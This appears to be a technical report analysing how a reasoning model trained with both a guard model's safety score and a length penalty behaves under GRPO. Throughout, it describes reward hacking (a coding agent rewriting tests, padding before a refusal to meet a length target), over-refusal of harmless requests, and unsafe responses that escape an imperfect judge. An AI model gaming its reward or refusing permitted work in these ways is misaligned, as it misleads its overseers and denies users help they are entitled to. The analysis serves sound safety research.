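# Training reasoning models on a judge's safety score and a length penalty together: what can go wrong

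## How a safety score and a length penalty enter one reward

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are widely used examples. Developers often train such a model further by reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. One possible reward adds a safety score from a second language model and a penalty on long reasoning. Each term is common on its own, but few published experiments use both. The closest match, *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), combines a safety score from Llama Guard 3 with a length penalty.

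The length penalty is meant to save computing time, which grows with every token (a word or part of a word) the model generates. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, point out that reasoning models often use thousands of tokens on a problem that needs far fewer. They attribute this partly to the usual reward, which is the same whether the model reaches a correct answer after 50 tokens or 2,000. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Zhu and Li (2025), calls this overthinking and notes that it happens even on trivial questions, where it makes users wait needlessly.

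A safety score is useful because reasoning models still answer many requests they should decline. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, an independent classifier rated only 59% of baseline responses from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, as safe on a test set of mostly harmful prompts. Training a model to reduce these unsafe responses requires scoring every response it produces during training. That is far more than people could read, so another language model does the scoring.

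### One round of training

The model under training is the policy, and one complete response sampled from it is a rollout. The algorithm in most of the work discussed here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A round of GRPO starts with a prompt, for which the policy writes a group of rollouts. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 per question, and later studies often use 16. A scorer gives each rollout *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

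$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the number of rollouts in the group. The advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout scored than the others for the same prompt. Training then makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more probable and the tokens of rollouts with negative advantages less probable. A clip on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model limit how much the policy changes in any single round.

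If the judge scores three of four rollouts as safe (reward 1) and one as unsafe (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each safe rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.5 = 0.5, and the unsafe one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.5 = −1.5.

Those figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by *G* − 1. Dividing by *G* instead gives 0.58 and −1.73. Papers differ on which they use. For a group of two with rewards 0 and 1, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, reports advantages of ±0.7071, while Lee and colleagues' corresponding derivation gives ±1. *OR Else* (2026) lists the convention among the things that affect the estimate. Its formula also adds a small constant to the denominator so that a group with nearly identical rewards does not cause a division by zero.

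In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. The judge's score for the final answer therefore also affects how the chain of thought is trained, whether or not the judge saw it.

### What the judge reads and returns

A judge is a language model that scores the policy's outputs. A guard model is a judge trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. The original Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) reads a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, and the conversation. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a line with the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's worked example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant replies that the user should steal one from a zoo. Llama Guard classifies the question as safe and the reply as unsafe, under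 criminal planning.

A developer can turn a guard model's verdict into a reward by counting "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0, or by using the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its verdict, which gives a graded score between 0 and 1. Qwen3Guard, a newer guard model, adds a middle label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. When it assesses a response, it also classifies the response as a refusal or non-refusal.

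The developer must also decide which text the judge sees. If the judge sees only the final answer, harmful detail in the chain of thought does not directly lower the reward, even though anyone who runs an openly released model can read that text. A length penalty would still apply to the chain of thought, so training would directly push the reasoning to be shorter but not safer.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* takes the stricter course. Its simplest reward pays 1 only if the guard model labels both the thinking and the final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise, with "controversial" counting as not safe. This asks more of the guard model, because chains of thought are long, informal and badly organised. On the Qwen team's hand-labelled test of such material, Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 score of 72.0 and the later Llama Guard 4 only 59.3, against 84.0 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in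 its strict setting. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe texts that get flagged; 100 is perfect.)

When the judge scores the chain of thought, the safety score may favour short reasoning even without a length penalty, because a longer text gives the judge more sentences to object to. For example, a model that spells out what a harmful request would involve and then declines may lose the safety reward for spelling it out. This is an inference, and nobody has measured the effect in the work cited here.

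### Three ways to charge for length

Almost all published length terms come from training on mathematics, where the other term in the reward is correctness. In the formulas below, *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the response's length in tokens, and *L* is the maximum length. A developer training for safety would replace *c* with the judge's score.

The plainest version is a linear penalty:

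$$r = c - \alpha\,\frac{\ell}{L}$$

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses this form and advises a fairly small α, so that the penalty does not disturb the main reward too much. Lee and colleagues test it with α = 0.3. Suppose the safe rollouts in the group of four above have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the unsafe one has 400. With α = 0.3 and *L* = 4,000, the penalty changes their advantages from 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5 to 0.66, 0.50, 0.33 and −1.49. The unsafe rollout's advantage barely changes, while the shortest safe rollout's advantage becomes twice that of the longest. In a uniform group, where all four safety scores are equal, the advantages would differ only because of length.

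A second design charges for missing a requested length. It comes from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, who add an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each prompt and set the reward to

$$r = c - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - \ell|$$

with α = 0.0003 and targets drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. Missing it by more than about 3,333 tokens costs more than a correct answer earns. The penalty works in both directions, so a response of 500 tokens to a request for 3,000 loses 0.75. It is really a penalty for disobedience about length, and it rewards brevity only when the prompt asks for brevity. Aggarwal and Welleck also train a variant, L1-Max, that treats the target as a ceiling. Its reward is *c* multiplied by a factor that falls as the response gets longer, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

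$$r = c \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - \ell) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The Korean company Naver has used these rewards to train a model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact-length reward, followed by about 100 with L1-Max, at budgets of up to 16,384 tokens.

The remaining design pays for brevity only when the answer is correct. The version that Lee and colleagues test is

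$$r = c + 0.3\,c\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

For a correct answer, each extra token lowers the reward by the same amount under the correct-only bonus as under the linear penalty. For wrong answers, the linear penalty still gives a short one more than a long one, while the correct-only bonus gives both nothing. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, get a similar effect by multiplying the correctness reward by a length factor. A correct answer earns 1 − α·*f*, where *f* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with length, and a wrong answer earns 0. Since α is below 1, even a very long correct answer earns more than any wrong one. They measure length relative to the other correct responses to the same prompt, which, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains, avoids over-penalizing responses to hard problems that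 need long reasoning.

Length rewards have no standard form. Zhu and Li compare eleven, and only four of them count length for correct answers alone.

### Sum, product and gate

These formulas use three ways of joining two terms. A sum adds them, usually with a weight on one, and a product multiplies them. A gate includes one term only when a condition is met, for instance the length reward only when the safety score reaches a threshold. According to Liu and colleagues, the usual practice with several rewards is to sum them all and optimize the total with GRPO.

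The choice can decide which of two responses training favours. Suppose that a harmful prompt yields a safe response of 3,600 tokens and an unsafe one of 200, and that the maximum length *L* is 4,000. A length reward of 1 − ℓ/*L* is then 0.10 for the long response and 0.95 for the short one. The sum adds half the length reward to the safety score, and the gate does so only if the safety score is at least 0.5. Each cell gives the reward for the long safe response, then the reward for the short unsafe one.

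| Rule | Judge right and certain (scores 1 and 0) | Judge right but unsure (0.7 and 0.3) | Judge wrong about the unsafe response (1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.05 and 0.475 | 0.75 and 0.775 | 1.05 and 1.475 |
| Product | 0.10 and 0 | 0.07 and 0.285 | 0.10 and 0.95 |
| Gate | 1.05 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.30 | 1.05 and 1.475 |

When the judge is certain and correct, all three rules rank the safe response first. When the judge is uncertain, the sum and the product rank the unsafe response first, and only the gate still favors the safe one. When the judge scores the unsafe response as fully safe, all three rules prefer it, because only length then separates the two rewards. A gate therefore prevents the length reward from outweighing a correct safety score, but it doesn't protect against a mistaken score.

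In a group of just these two rollouts, the 0.025 gap in the middle column produces the same advantages as a gap of 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The product in the table can shrink a long response's reward almost to zero. A weaker length penalty, with a factor of 1 − 0.3ℓ/*L*, would give the unsure judge's pair rewards of 0.51 and 0.30, which is the right order. The sum also depends on how heavily length is weighted. If the judge is certain and right, the sum puts the responses in the wrong order only when the weight on the length reward exceeds about 1.18.

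The published L1 coefficient already falls outside that margin for some prompts. Suppose a safety score replaces correctness in Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-length reward, and the prompt asks for 200 tokens. The long safe response gets 1 − 0.0003 × 3,400 = −0.02 and the short unsafe one gets 0, so the reward favors the unsafe response even with a perfect judge. If the prompt asks for 3,600 tokens, the safe response gets 1 and the unsafe one gets −1.02. L1-Max, with the same coefficient and a target of 200, gives both responses 0, so it favors neither. This pair of responses is invented, and a policy that has learned to obey the length instruction would seldom write 3,600 tokens when the prompt asks for 200, though a policy early in training might.

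Changing the weight on a length reward does not reliably change its effect. In mathematics training, Liu and colleagues cut the weight from 1 to 0.5 and saw little change in how often responses exceeded the length limit. The policy tended to maximise whichever reward was easier, and length was easier than correctness. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Length may not be easier than a safety score, since a policy can raise that score by refusing, which is not hard to learn.

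### Reward hacking and over-refusal

The developer wants a model that is safe, useful and efficient, but the reward is computed only from a judge's verdict and a token count. The model can therefore get a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, which is called reward hacking. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might rewrite the tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats reward hacking as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, high scores and real quality go together. Harder optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where a high score may no longer indicate high quality.

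Over-refusal is when a policy declines harmless requests, such as "How to make a cake". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* warns that a reward for safety alone may teach a model to refuse everything, since a refusal is almost never unsafe. The Qwen team trained its guard model on pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that it would not learn to treat the word "make" as a danger sign.

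All three rules can give a refusal a higher reward than a good answer, even when the judge scores both correctly, because the refusal is shorter. Suppose a model answers the cake question once with a good recipe, using 1,500 tokens including its reasoning, and once with a 50-token refusal, and the judge scores both as safe. The sum in the table gives the recipe 1.31 and the refusal 1.49. The gate gives the same rewards because both responses pass its safety test, and the product gives 0.63 and 0.99.

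## What the arithmetic of the reward predicts

The reward formulas imply two predictions, each of which holds only if the assumptions used to derive it do. First, a one-line refusal gets the highest reward on any prompt. Second, when every rollout in a group gets the same safety score, only differences in length affect what the policy learns.

### The response that earns the most

A policy that answers every prompt with a one-sentence refusal would get the full safety score and nearly the full length reward, so no other policy could score noticeably higher. This assumes that guard models score refusals as safe, that refusals are short, and that nothing in the reward favors helpful answers.

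Guard models probably score refusals as safe, judging by their training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited two datasets that developers use to train guard models. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals among the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". Meta and Alibaba have not disclosed the training data of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, but both models behave as if they had learned the same association. Adding a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to a harmful response sometimes changes their verdict to safe. The WildGuardMix count covers only harmful prompts, but a refusal of a harmless prompt should be even more likely to pass, since neither the prompt nor the reply contains anything harmful. A judge that also reads the chain of thought may, as noted earlier,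 favour refusing with little reasoning.

Refusals are not always short. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts models' refusals by the reason given. Only 23% were bare, meaning they gave no reason, while 70% gave an ethical one. Older models were terser, and 92% of GPT-4o's refusals were bare. The argument still holds, because it requires only that the policy *can* refuse briefly. Training would then favour bare refusals over explained ones.

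The policy must also be able to refuse without much reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point at which four open reasoning models decide whether to refuse. In distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's outputs, small differences in the opening sentence of the chain of thought could settle whether the model refused. So a model can refuse without long reasoning. It may well need long reasoning to refuse the right requests, but on harmless prompts this reward does not depend on refusing the right ones.

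The remaining premise, that helpfulness earns no reward, holds when the reward has only these two terms. It no longer holds once a developer adds a term for helpfulness or a penalty for needless refusals. The Qwen team added such a penalty after a reward based on the guard model alone produced a very safe model that refused far too much.

Even if all three premises hold, "Paris" and an empty reply can also earn a high reward, because both are short and safe. Refusals stand out because the starting model already writes them, and GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. If the starting model refuses a given harmless prompt once in 1,000 tries, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain a refusal, so learning directly from these refusals would be slow at first.

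The model probably learns to refuse faster on harmful prompts, where refusals are common and both reward terms favour them, and the habit can then spread to harmless prompts. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a defence policy that was trained only on adversarial prompts but learned to put a refusal in front of harmless ones too. With such a prefix, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct declined a school arithmetic problem it would otherwise have solved. That training had no length penalty, so the result is evidence that refusals can spread but doesn't show how much a length penalty would add.

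A limit on drift from the starting model also holds the policy back. When training maximises expected reward minus τ times the divergence from a reference model, the best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\tau}$$

In the cake question, the summed reward is 0.18 higher for the 50-token refusal than for the 1,500-token recipe. The formula multiplies the odds of refusing by *e* to the power 0.18/τ. Starting from one refusal in 1,000, the refusal rate ends at 0.6% if τ is 0.1, at about 8.5% if τ is 0.04, and at practically 100% if τ is 0.01. These figures treat the recipe and the refusal as the only options, and they use raw rewards. GRPO usually enlarges small gaps, so the same τ would restrain the policy less. A short training run may also end well before the policy reaches these rates. The reward gap therefore pushes the policy toward refusing, but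 how far a given run goes depends on settings that the refusal argument leaves out.

The form of the length penalty matters too. Under Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-length reward, with a safety score in place of correctness and a request for 3,000 tokens, a 50-token refusal earns 0.115. A harmless 3,000-token recipe earns 1, and so does a refusal that follows 2,950 tokens of innocuous filler. The prediction is therefore that the model will pad before refusing, which would save no computing time. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image captioning, gives some support for the idea that this penalty pulls lengths towards the target. It avoided a linear penalty of this type because such a penalty can draw caption lengths to the reference length too early in training.

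Under L1-Max, the variant that treats the target as a ceiling, the incentive to refuse depends on the target length. At a target of 3,000 tokens, the length factor reaches its maximum for anything under about 1,333 tokens, so a terse refusal and a 1,300-token recipe receive the same factor. At a target of 1,000, the incentive to refuse returns because the refusal receives 0.785 and an 800-token answer receives 0.56.

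### When every rollout gets the same safety score

In a uniform group with safety score *s* and a linear length penalty, the rewards are *r*ᵢ = *s* − αℓᵢ/*L*. Subtracting the group mean removes *s*, and dividing by the standard deviation removes α and *L*:

$$A_i = \frac{-\frac{\alpha}{L}\,(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})}{\frac{\alpha}{L}\,\text{std}(\ell)} = -\frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{\text{std}(\ell)}$$

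Four safe rollouts of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens have a mean length of 250 and a standard deviation of 111.8. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether α is 0.3 or 0.003. (With the sample standard deviation they are ±1.16 and ±0.39, again for any α.) Lowering the coefficient to make the penalty gentler therefore doesn't change the advantages in these groups.

In the earlier mixed group of three safe rollouts and one unsafe one, a 2,000-token difference in length between safe rollouts produced a gap of only 0.33 between their advantages. In the uniform group, a 300-token difference produces a gap of 2.3 under the same convention.

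Only the small constant in the denominator limits this cancellation. If that constant is 10⁻⁶, α would have to fall to about 0.00004 before the advantages in the four-rollout example halved.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proved the same cancellation for a different side reward and then tested it. The models were agents doing household tasks in a text simulation, with a large reward for success and a small one for predicting what they would observe next. Early on, most groups contained only failures, so nearly all the variation in reward came from the small reward. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages were similar in size each time, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of a run without the side reward. This is good evidence that the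 algebra matters in practice, though the experiment involved neither a judge nor a length penalty. A model can also increase a prediction reward by seeking out predictable situations.

If all four rollouts are unsafe, the numbers are the same and the shortest harmful answer gets +1.34, so the immediate update makes that answer more likely. Without a length term, this group would have given the policy no training signal. The pressure towards brevity might eventually help by leading the policy to sample a refusal, which is short.

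How often this happens depends on how safe the policy already is. If each rollout is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share of uniform groups is *p* to the power *G* plus (1 − *p*) to the power *G*:

| Share of rollouts that are safe | Uniform groups, *G* = 8 | Uniform groups, *G* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 80% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |

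These estimates are low because real prompts differ in difficulty. If the policy is always safe on 90% of prompts and safe half the time on the rest, the overall rate is still 95%, but 90% of groups of eight are uniform. So as safety training succeeds, a growing share of the updates depends only on length.

The effect is weaker in nearly uniform groups. A safe rollout gets a negative advantage once it exceeds the group's mean length by more than (1 − *p*)*L*/α tokens, where *p* is now the share of safe rollouts in that group. With α = 0.3 and *L* = 4,000, this margin is 3,333 tokens when three of four rollouts are safe, 833 when 15 of 16 are, and zero when all are. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics, in that when 15 of 16 answers are correct, correct answers of above-average length may unavoidably get negative advantages. It proposes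 choosing the coefficient so that a top-scoring response of average length never gets a negative advantage, and notes that this can fail when every response earns the maximum.

The calculation assumes a judge that returns only 0 or 1. A judge that returns a probability will rarely give two rollouts the same score. In the four-rollout example with α = 0.3, the length term has a standard deviation of about 0.008. If the judge's probabilities for four plainly safe responses vary much less than that, length still mostly determines the advantages. GRPO amplifies the judge's noise if the probabilities vary much more. Changing α has a substantial effect on the advantages only when the two spreads are similar.

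### What a gate on safety repairs

If the judge's scores are right, a gate on safety makes every reward in an all-unsafe group 0. Every advantage is then also 0, so the length penalty doesn't favor short harmful answers over long ones.

When the judge scores every rollout in a group as safe, they all pass the gate, and their advantages are the same as they would be without it. Needless refusals also pass. Suppose the policy answers the cake question with three recipes of 1,200, 1,500 and 1,800 tokens and one 50-token refusal, and the judge correctly scores all four as safe. The recipes have advantages of −0.09, −0.55 and −1.00, and the refusal has an advantage of +1.64, so training makes only the refusal more likely.

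With a safety score alone, a group containing both recipes and refusals would produce no update, because the judge scores both the same. Any rise in refusals on harmless prompts would have to spread from other prompts or come from the judge's mistakes. The length penalty directly pushes the model towards refusing harmless prompts, where refusing is wrong. To remove that push, a gate would need to test whether the response was helpful as well as safe.

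Gating can also give a correct answer a negative advantage in a mixed group. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong answers. Before any length penalty, the correct answers each have an advantage of 1. A length penalty on correct answers only changes the six rewards to 0.73, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, and the third correct answer's advantage drops to −0.17. (The two advantages are calculated with different conventions for the standard deviation, but the sign changes under either.) Training then makes that answer less likely, because its reward is below the group's average, even though it is higher than that of any wrong answer. In safety training, the policy could similarly learn to avoid a long, careful and safe response.

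*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) raises another objection to gating, that wrong answers lower the baseline and so exaggerate the length penalty on correct ones. The algebra is right, but the effect is less serious than it sounds. If half the responses in a group are safe and those average 2,000 tokens, the formula in effect compares the length of each safe response with 1,000 tokens, but it also gives each one a bonus of 0.5 for being safe. At α = 0.3 and *L* = 4,000, a safe response of average length therefore keeps an advantage of 0.425 before normalisation. The lower baseline also doesn't change the difference between two safe responses.

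A simpler change is to replace the sliding penalty with a limit. Liu and colleagues gave a length reward of 1 to any response of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 to anything longer. The cake recipes and the refusal would then tie, and the group would produce no update. Groups with responses on both sides of the limit would still produce full-sized updates.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues object to summing rewards because the sum loses information. Their example has two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. In the setting of this report, one reward would mean "safe" and the other "short enough". Each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. The advantages are the ±0.71 mentioned earlier whether the two totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. Training therefore responds no more strongly to a rollout that beats the other on both safety and length than to one that beats it on length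 alone.

Ye and colleagues extend the point to graded rewards. With three or more rollouts, and the others held fixed, any two responses with the same total reward receive the same advantage. For example, a response with a safety score of 0.9 and a length reward of 0.3 is treated the same as one with a safety score of 0.4 and a length reward of 0.8. This is partly inherent in adding two rewards, which sets an exchange rate between them, but few developers would knowingly choose this rate.

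The remedy, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, adds the normalised values with optional weights, then rescales the sums across the batch. Before rescaling, a rollout that wins on one reward gets +0.71, and one that wins on both gets +1.41.

GDPO does not help with the conflict that matters most here, between a rollout that is safe but too long and one that is unsafe but short. Both have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives both an advantage of 0. GDPO gives the safe rollout +0.71 for safety and −0.71 for length, which also sum to 0. With equal weights, the advantages also sum to 0 for every rollout in a three-rollout case that Liu and colleagues offer as one where GDPO does better. The rewards in that case are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each reward's own advantages are non-zero. Unequal weights would break the tie, as they would in an ordinary weighted sum.

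In a uniform group, the safety part is zero and the length part has its full spread, so length still determines the update, but its weight now affects the update's size. With a weight of 0.1, the advantages in the four-rollout example start at ±0.13 and ±0.04 instead of ±1.34 and ±0.45. Rescaling across the batch then partly reverses this reduction. With groups of eight, the length updates in uniform groups end up at roughly a sixth of their size under GRPO if 95% of rollouts are safe, and about a third if 99% are safe. If every group in the batch is uniform, the weight cancels completely and the advantages return to ±1.34 and ±0.45.

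GDPO normalises the length reward by itself, so an α inside that reward cancels in every group, including mixed ones. Switching to GDPO without changing the settings therefore leaves α with no effect. Only a weight applied after the normalisation has any effect. The table shows this for the earlier mixed group, leaving out the rescaling across the batch.

| Rollout | GRPO on the sum, α = 0.3 | Separate, equal weights | Separate, length weight 0.3 |
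|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 1,000 tokens | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Safe, 2,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Safe, 3,000 tokens | 0.33 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| Unsafe, 400 tokens | −1.49 | −0.45 | −1.19 |

With equal weights, the longest safe response ends up below the unsafe one. This happens whenever the length weight exceeds about 0.88.

In Liu and colleagues' own experiments on tool use, mathematics and code, GDPO mostly beat GRPO. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of annotated training logs, records four attempts at normalising each reward separately, none of which beat a baseline that gated the side rewards. It attributes the first attempt's failure to separate normalisation diluting the main signal, and recommends gating side rewards behind correctness. One of the four runs ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the logs are weak evidence against the method in general. However,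 the equal-weights column shows the same dilution.

Another option is to keep the summed reward and change the denominator. *TRiMS* (2026) subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This was meant to stabilize training when strict length limits leave few correct answers in a group, but it also suits groups whose rollouts all get the same safety score. If 95% of the batch is safe, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.22, and the shortest of the four safe rollouts gets an advantage of +0.05, compared with +1.34 under GRPO. The length penalty's coefficient matters again, because the denominator no longer cancels it. Dropping the denominator has a similar effect, and it fixed the training of Wang's agents. But when Liu and colleagues tried it, their tool-using model never learned the required output format.

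### Do the advantages diverge?

Lee and colleagues give a more alarming account of uniform groups. In their Proposition 1, they consider two wrong answers of different lengths, both with a length penalty. They derive advantages of +1 and −1, and then state that the advantages go to infinity as the lengths converge. On their account, groups of wrong answers occasionally cause extremely large updates and push the policy towards answers of zero length.

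The first half of the proposition is right and rules out the second. With two rewards, the distance of each from the mean is half the gap between them, and the standard deviation (dividing by *G*) is also half the gap, so the ratio is 1 however small the gap becomes. In their proof, Lee and colleagues write the advantage as the length difference divided by twice the standard deviation of length, then let the standard deviation shrink while the difference stays fixed. That can't happen with two rollouts, because the standard deviation is always half the difference. The ratio is also bounded in larger groups. Wang gives the maximum as (*n* − 1)/√*n* for *n* normalised values, which is 3.75 for a group of 16.

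A less dramatic problem is that a meaningless difference in length produces a full-sized update. Responses of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens receive advantages of +1 and −1, the same as responses of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. Only the small constant in the denominator reduces this effect, and only slightly. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, Lee and colleagues' maximum length of 8,192 tokens and a coefficient of 0.3, a one-token difference still yields advantages of about ±0.95.

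This explanation fits better than divergence does with their finding that training collapsed even when the weight on wrong answers' length was only 0.01. Such a small weight has little effect in a group with both right and wrong answers, but in a group of only wrong answers the weight cancels out, so its small size makes no difference.

The proof also assumes that longer wrong answers earn less, but the paper's formula for the runs with small weights subtracts 0.01(1 − ℓ/*L*) from a wrong answer's reward, so longer wrong answers earn *more*. If the training code followed that formula, pressure on wrong answers cannot have shortened the responses in those runs. Under the plain linear penalty, *c* − 0.3ℓ/*L*, longer wrong answers do earn less, as the proof assumes.

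Groups in which every answer is wrong are also rare in mathematics. Lee and colleagues calculate that a model with 20% accuracy on hard problems produces an all-wrong group of 16 only 2.8% of the time. A policy that is safe 95% of the time produces an all-safe group of 16 in 44% of cases. Safety training therefore has far more uniform groups, which matters if such groups do damage.

### When an imperfect judge makes a violation pay

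So far we have assumed that the judge's scores are correct. If the judge can miss things, we can use a calculation from the economics of crime that goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968. Breaking a rule is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) expresses the same condition as the chance of detection needed to deter someone, which equals the gain divided by the penalty.

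For a safety score with a linear length penalty, the gain from an unsafe response is the tokens it saves, and the penalty is the lost safety score. Suppose the judge flags unsafe responses with probability *q* and wrongly flags safe ones with probability *f*. The unsafe response then has the higher expected reward when

$$\alpha\,\frac{\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{unsafe}}}{L} > q - f$$

With α = 0.3 and *L* = 4,000, saving 2,000 tokens adds 0.15 to the reward. If the judge catches 70% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, an unsafe response that saves this many tokens still has a much lower expected reward than a safe one. But *q* is the detection rate for the particular kind of response that the policy is producing, and an average over a test set can hide a type of harm that the judge almost never catches. For that type, any saving in tokens gives the unsafe response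 a higher expected reward.

On openly harmful prompts, the safe response is usually shorter than the harmful one because it is a refusal, so the length penalty supports the safety score. The condition is more likely to hold where being safe takes tokens, for instance when the model has to reason to notice that an innocent-looking request is a disguised harmful one. Suppose this check takes 300 tokens, which adds 0.0225 to the length penalty, and the judge catches 80% of the harmful answers that the check would have prevented. If fewer than 2.8% of prompts are disguised in this way, the reward on average favours a policy that doesn't check.

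In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for agents that act through tools, where checking is worthwhile only if the reward it gives up is at most the probability of harm times the penalty. They also observed the result in training. All the requests were harmless, such as a customer's order change, but on two of the three benchmarks a hidden fact made the obvious action harmful in about 10% of cases. Each check slightly reduced the reward. On one benchmark, GRPO raised the share of the risky cases in which Qwen3-8B did harm from 31% to 86%. The reduction was for extra effort rather than for tokens, but of the experiments considered here, this one comes closest to the trade-off between safety and brevity.

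A heavier penalty for harm, the obvious fix suggested by Becker's calculation, does very little under GRPO. If one rollout in a group of eight does harm and the other seven earn about the same reward, the harmful rollout's advantage is close to −2.47 (using the sample standard deviation) whether the penalty is 1 or 8. In groups where nothing goes wrong, the penalty has no effect, and training keeps discouraging the check because it lowers the reward. Dong and colleagues multiplied the negative rewards by 4 and by 8, and most of the risky cases still ended in harm.

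Their remedy standardises the rewards within each group and weights the worst rollouts exponentially more. It lowered harm for every model they trained. Adding a length penalty could backfire, however, because the worst rollout in a group without any harm is the longest one. For four safe responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, their formula gives +0.98, +0.91, +0.44 and −2.33, so the longest would be penalised more heavily than under GRPO.

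## Experiments that trained with both terms

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 trained a model on safety and brevity together, or on similar objectives. Five never compare safety with and without the length term. The sixth does, but it applies its length penalty only to general-knowledge and reasoning prompts, not to the prompts it scores for safety. These studies therefore show how models behaved after training on both terms, but they seldom show which term caused the behavior.

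### The closest match

Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 models write chains of thought of roughly the length that a prompt asks for. The models were trained only on mathematics and science, and they respond unsafely to many jailbreak prompts, harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training. Balaji and colleagues, at Argonne National Laboratory, fine-tuned the 1.5-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions to make them safer while preserving control over length. They took prompts from the safety dataset SafeChain and added "Think for n tokens" to each, with n drawn at random between 0 and 4,000. The reward combined a safety score from Llama Guard 3 with L1's length penalty, and training ran for 300 iterations.

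The test used 60 jailbreak prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Each model answered every prompt once at each of four requested lengths, from 512 to 3,600 tokens, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers. The fine-tuned models gave safe answers more often than the originals, and the share of safe answers rose with the requested length.

At 512 tokens, 24 of 60 answers (40%) were safe. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/60), about 6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 28% to 52%. This uncertainty affects how to read the study's other experiment, which stored the models' weights with fewer bits to save computing time. Four-bit weights cut the safe share at 512 tokens from 40% to 10%, a loss of 18 safe answers, which is far too many to be explained by chance. Eight-bit weights lowered the safe share by 3 to 7 points, or two to four answers, which could easily be chance.

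Balaji and colleagues suggest that an 8-bit model can make up for this loss because it runs faster and can reason for longer in the same time, but their example for the smaller model doesn't support this. The 8-bit version took 19.1 seconds to write 2,048 tokens and scored 1.4 points lower on safety than the uncompressed version, which wrote 1,024 tokens in 14.9 seconds.

The 40% figure is also some evidence against the prediction that this kind of reward leads to universal refusal. Guard models nearly always rate refusals as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored close to 100% on this test. However, the run lasted only 300 iterations, and L1's exact-length penalty discourages brief refusals whenever a prompt asks for long reasoning.

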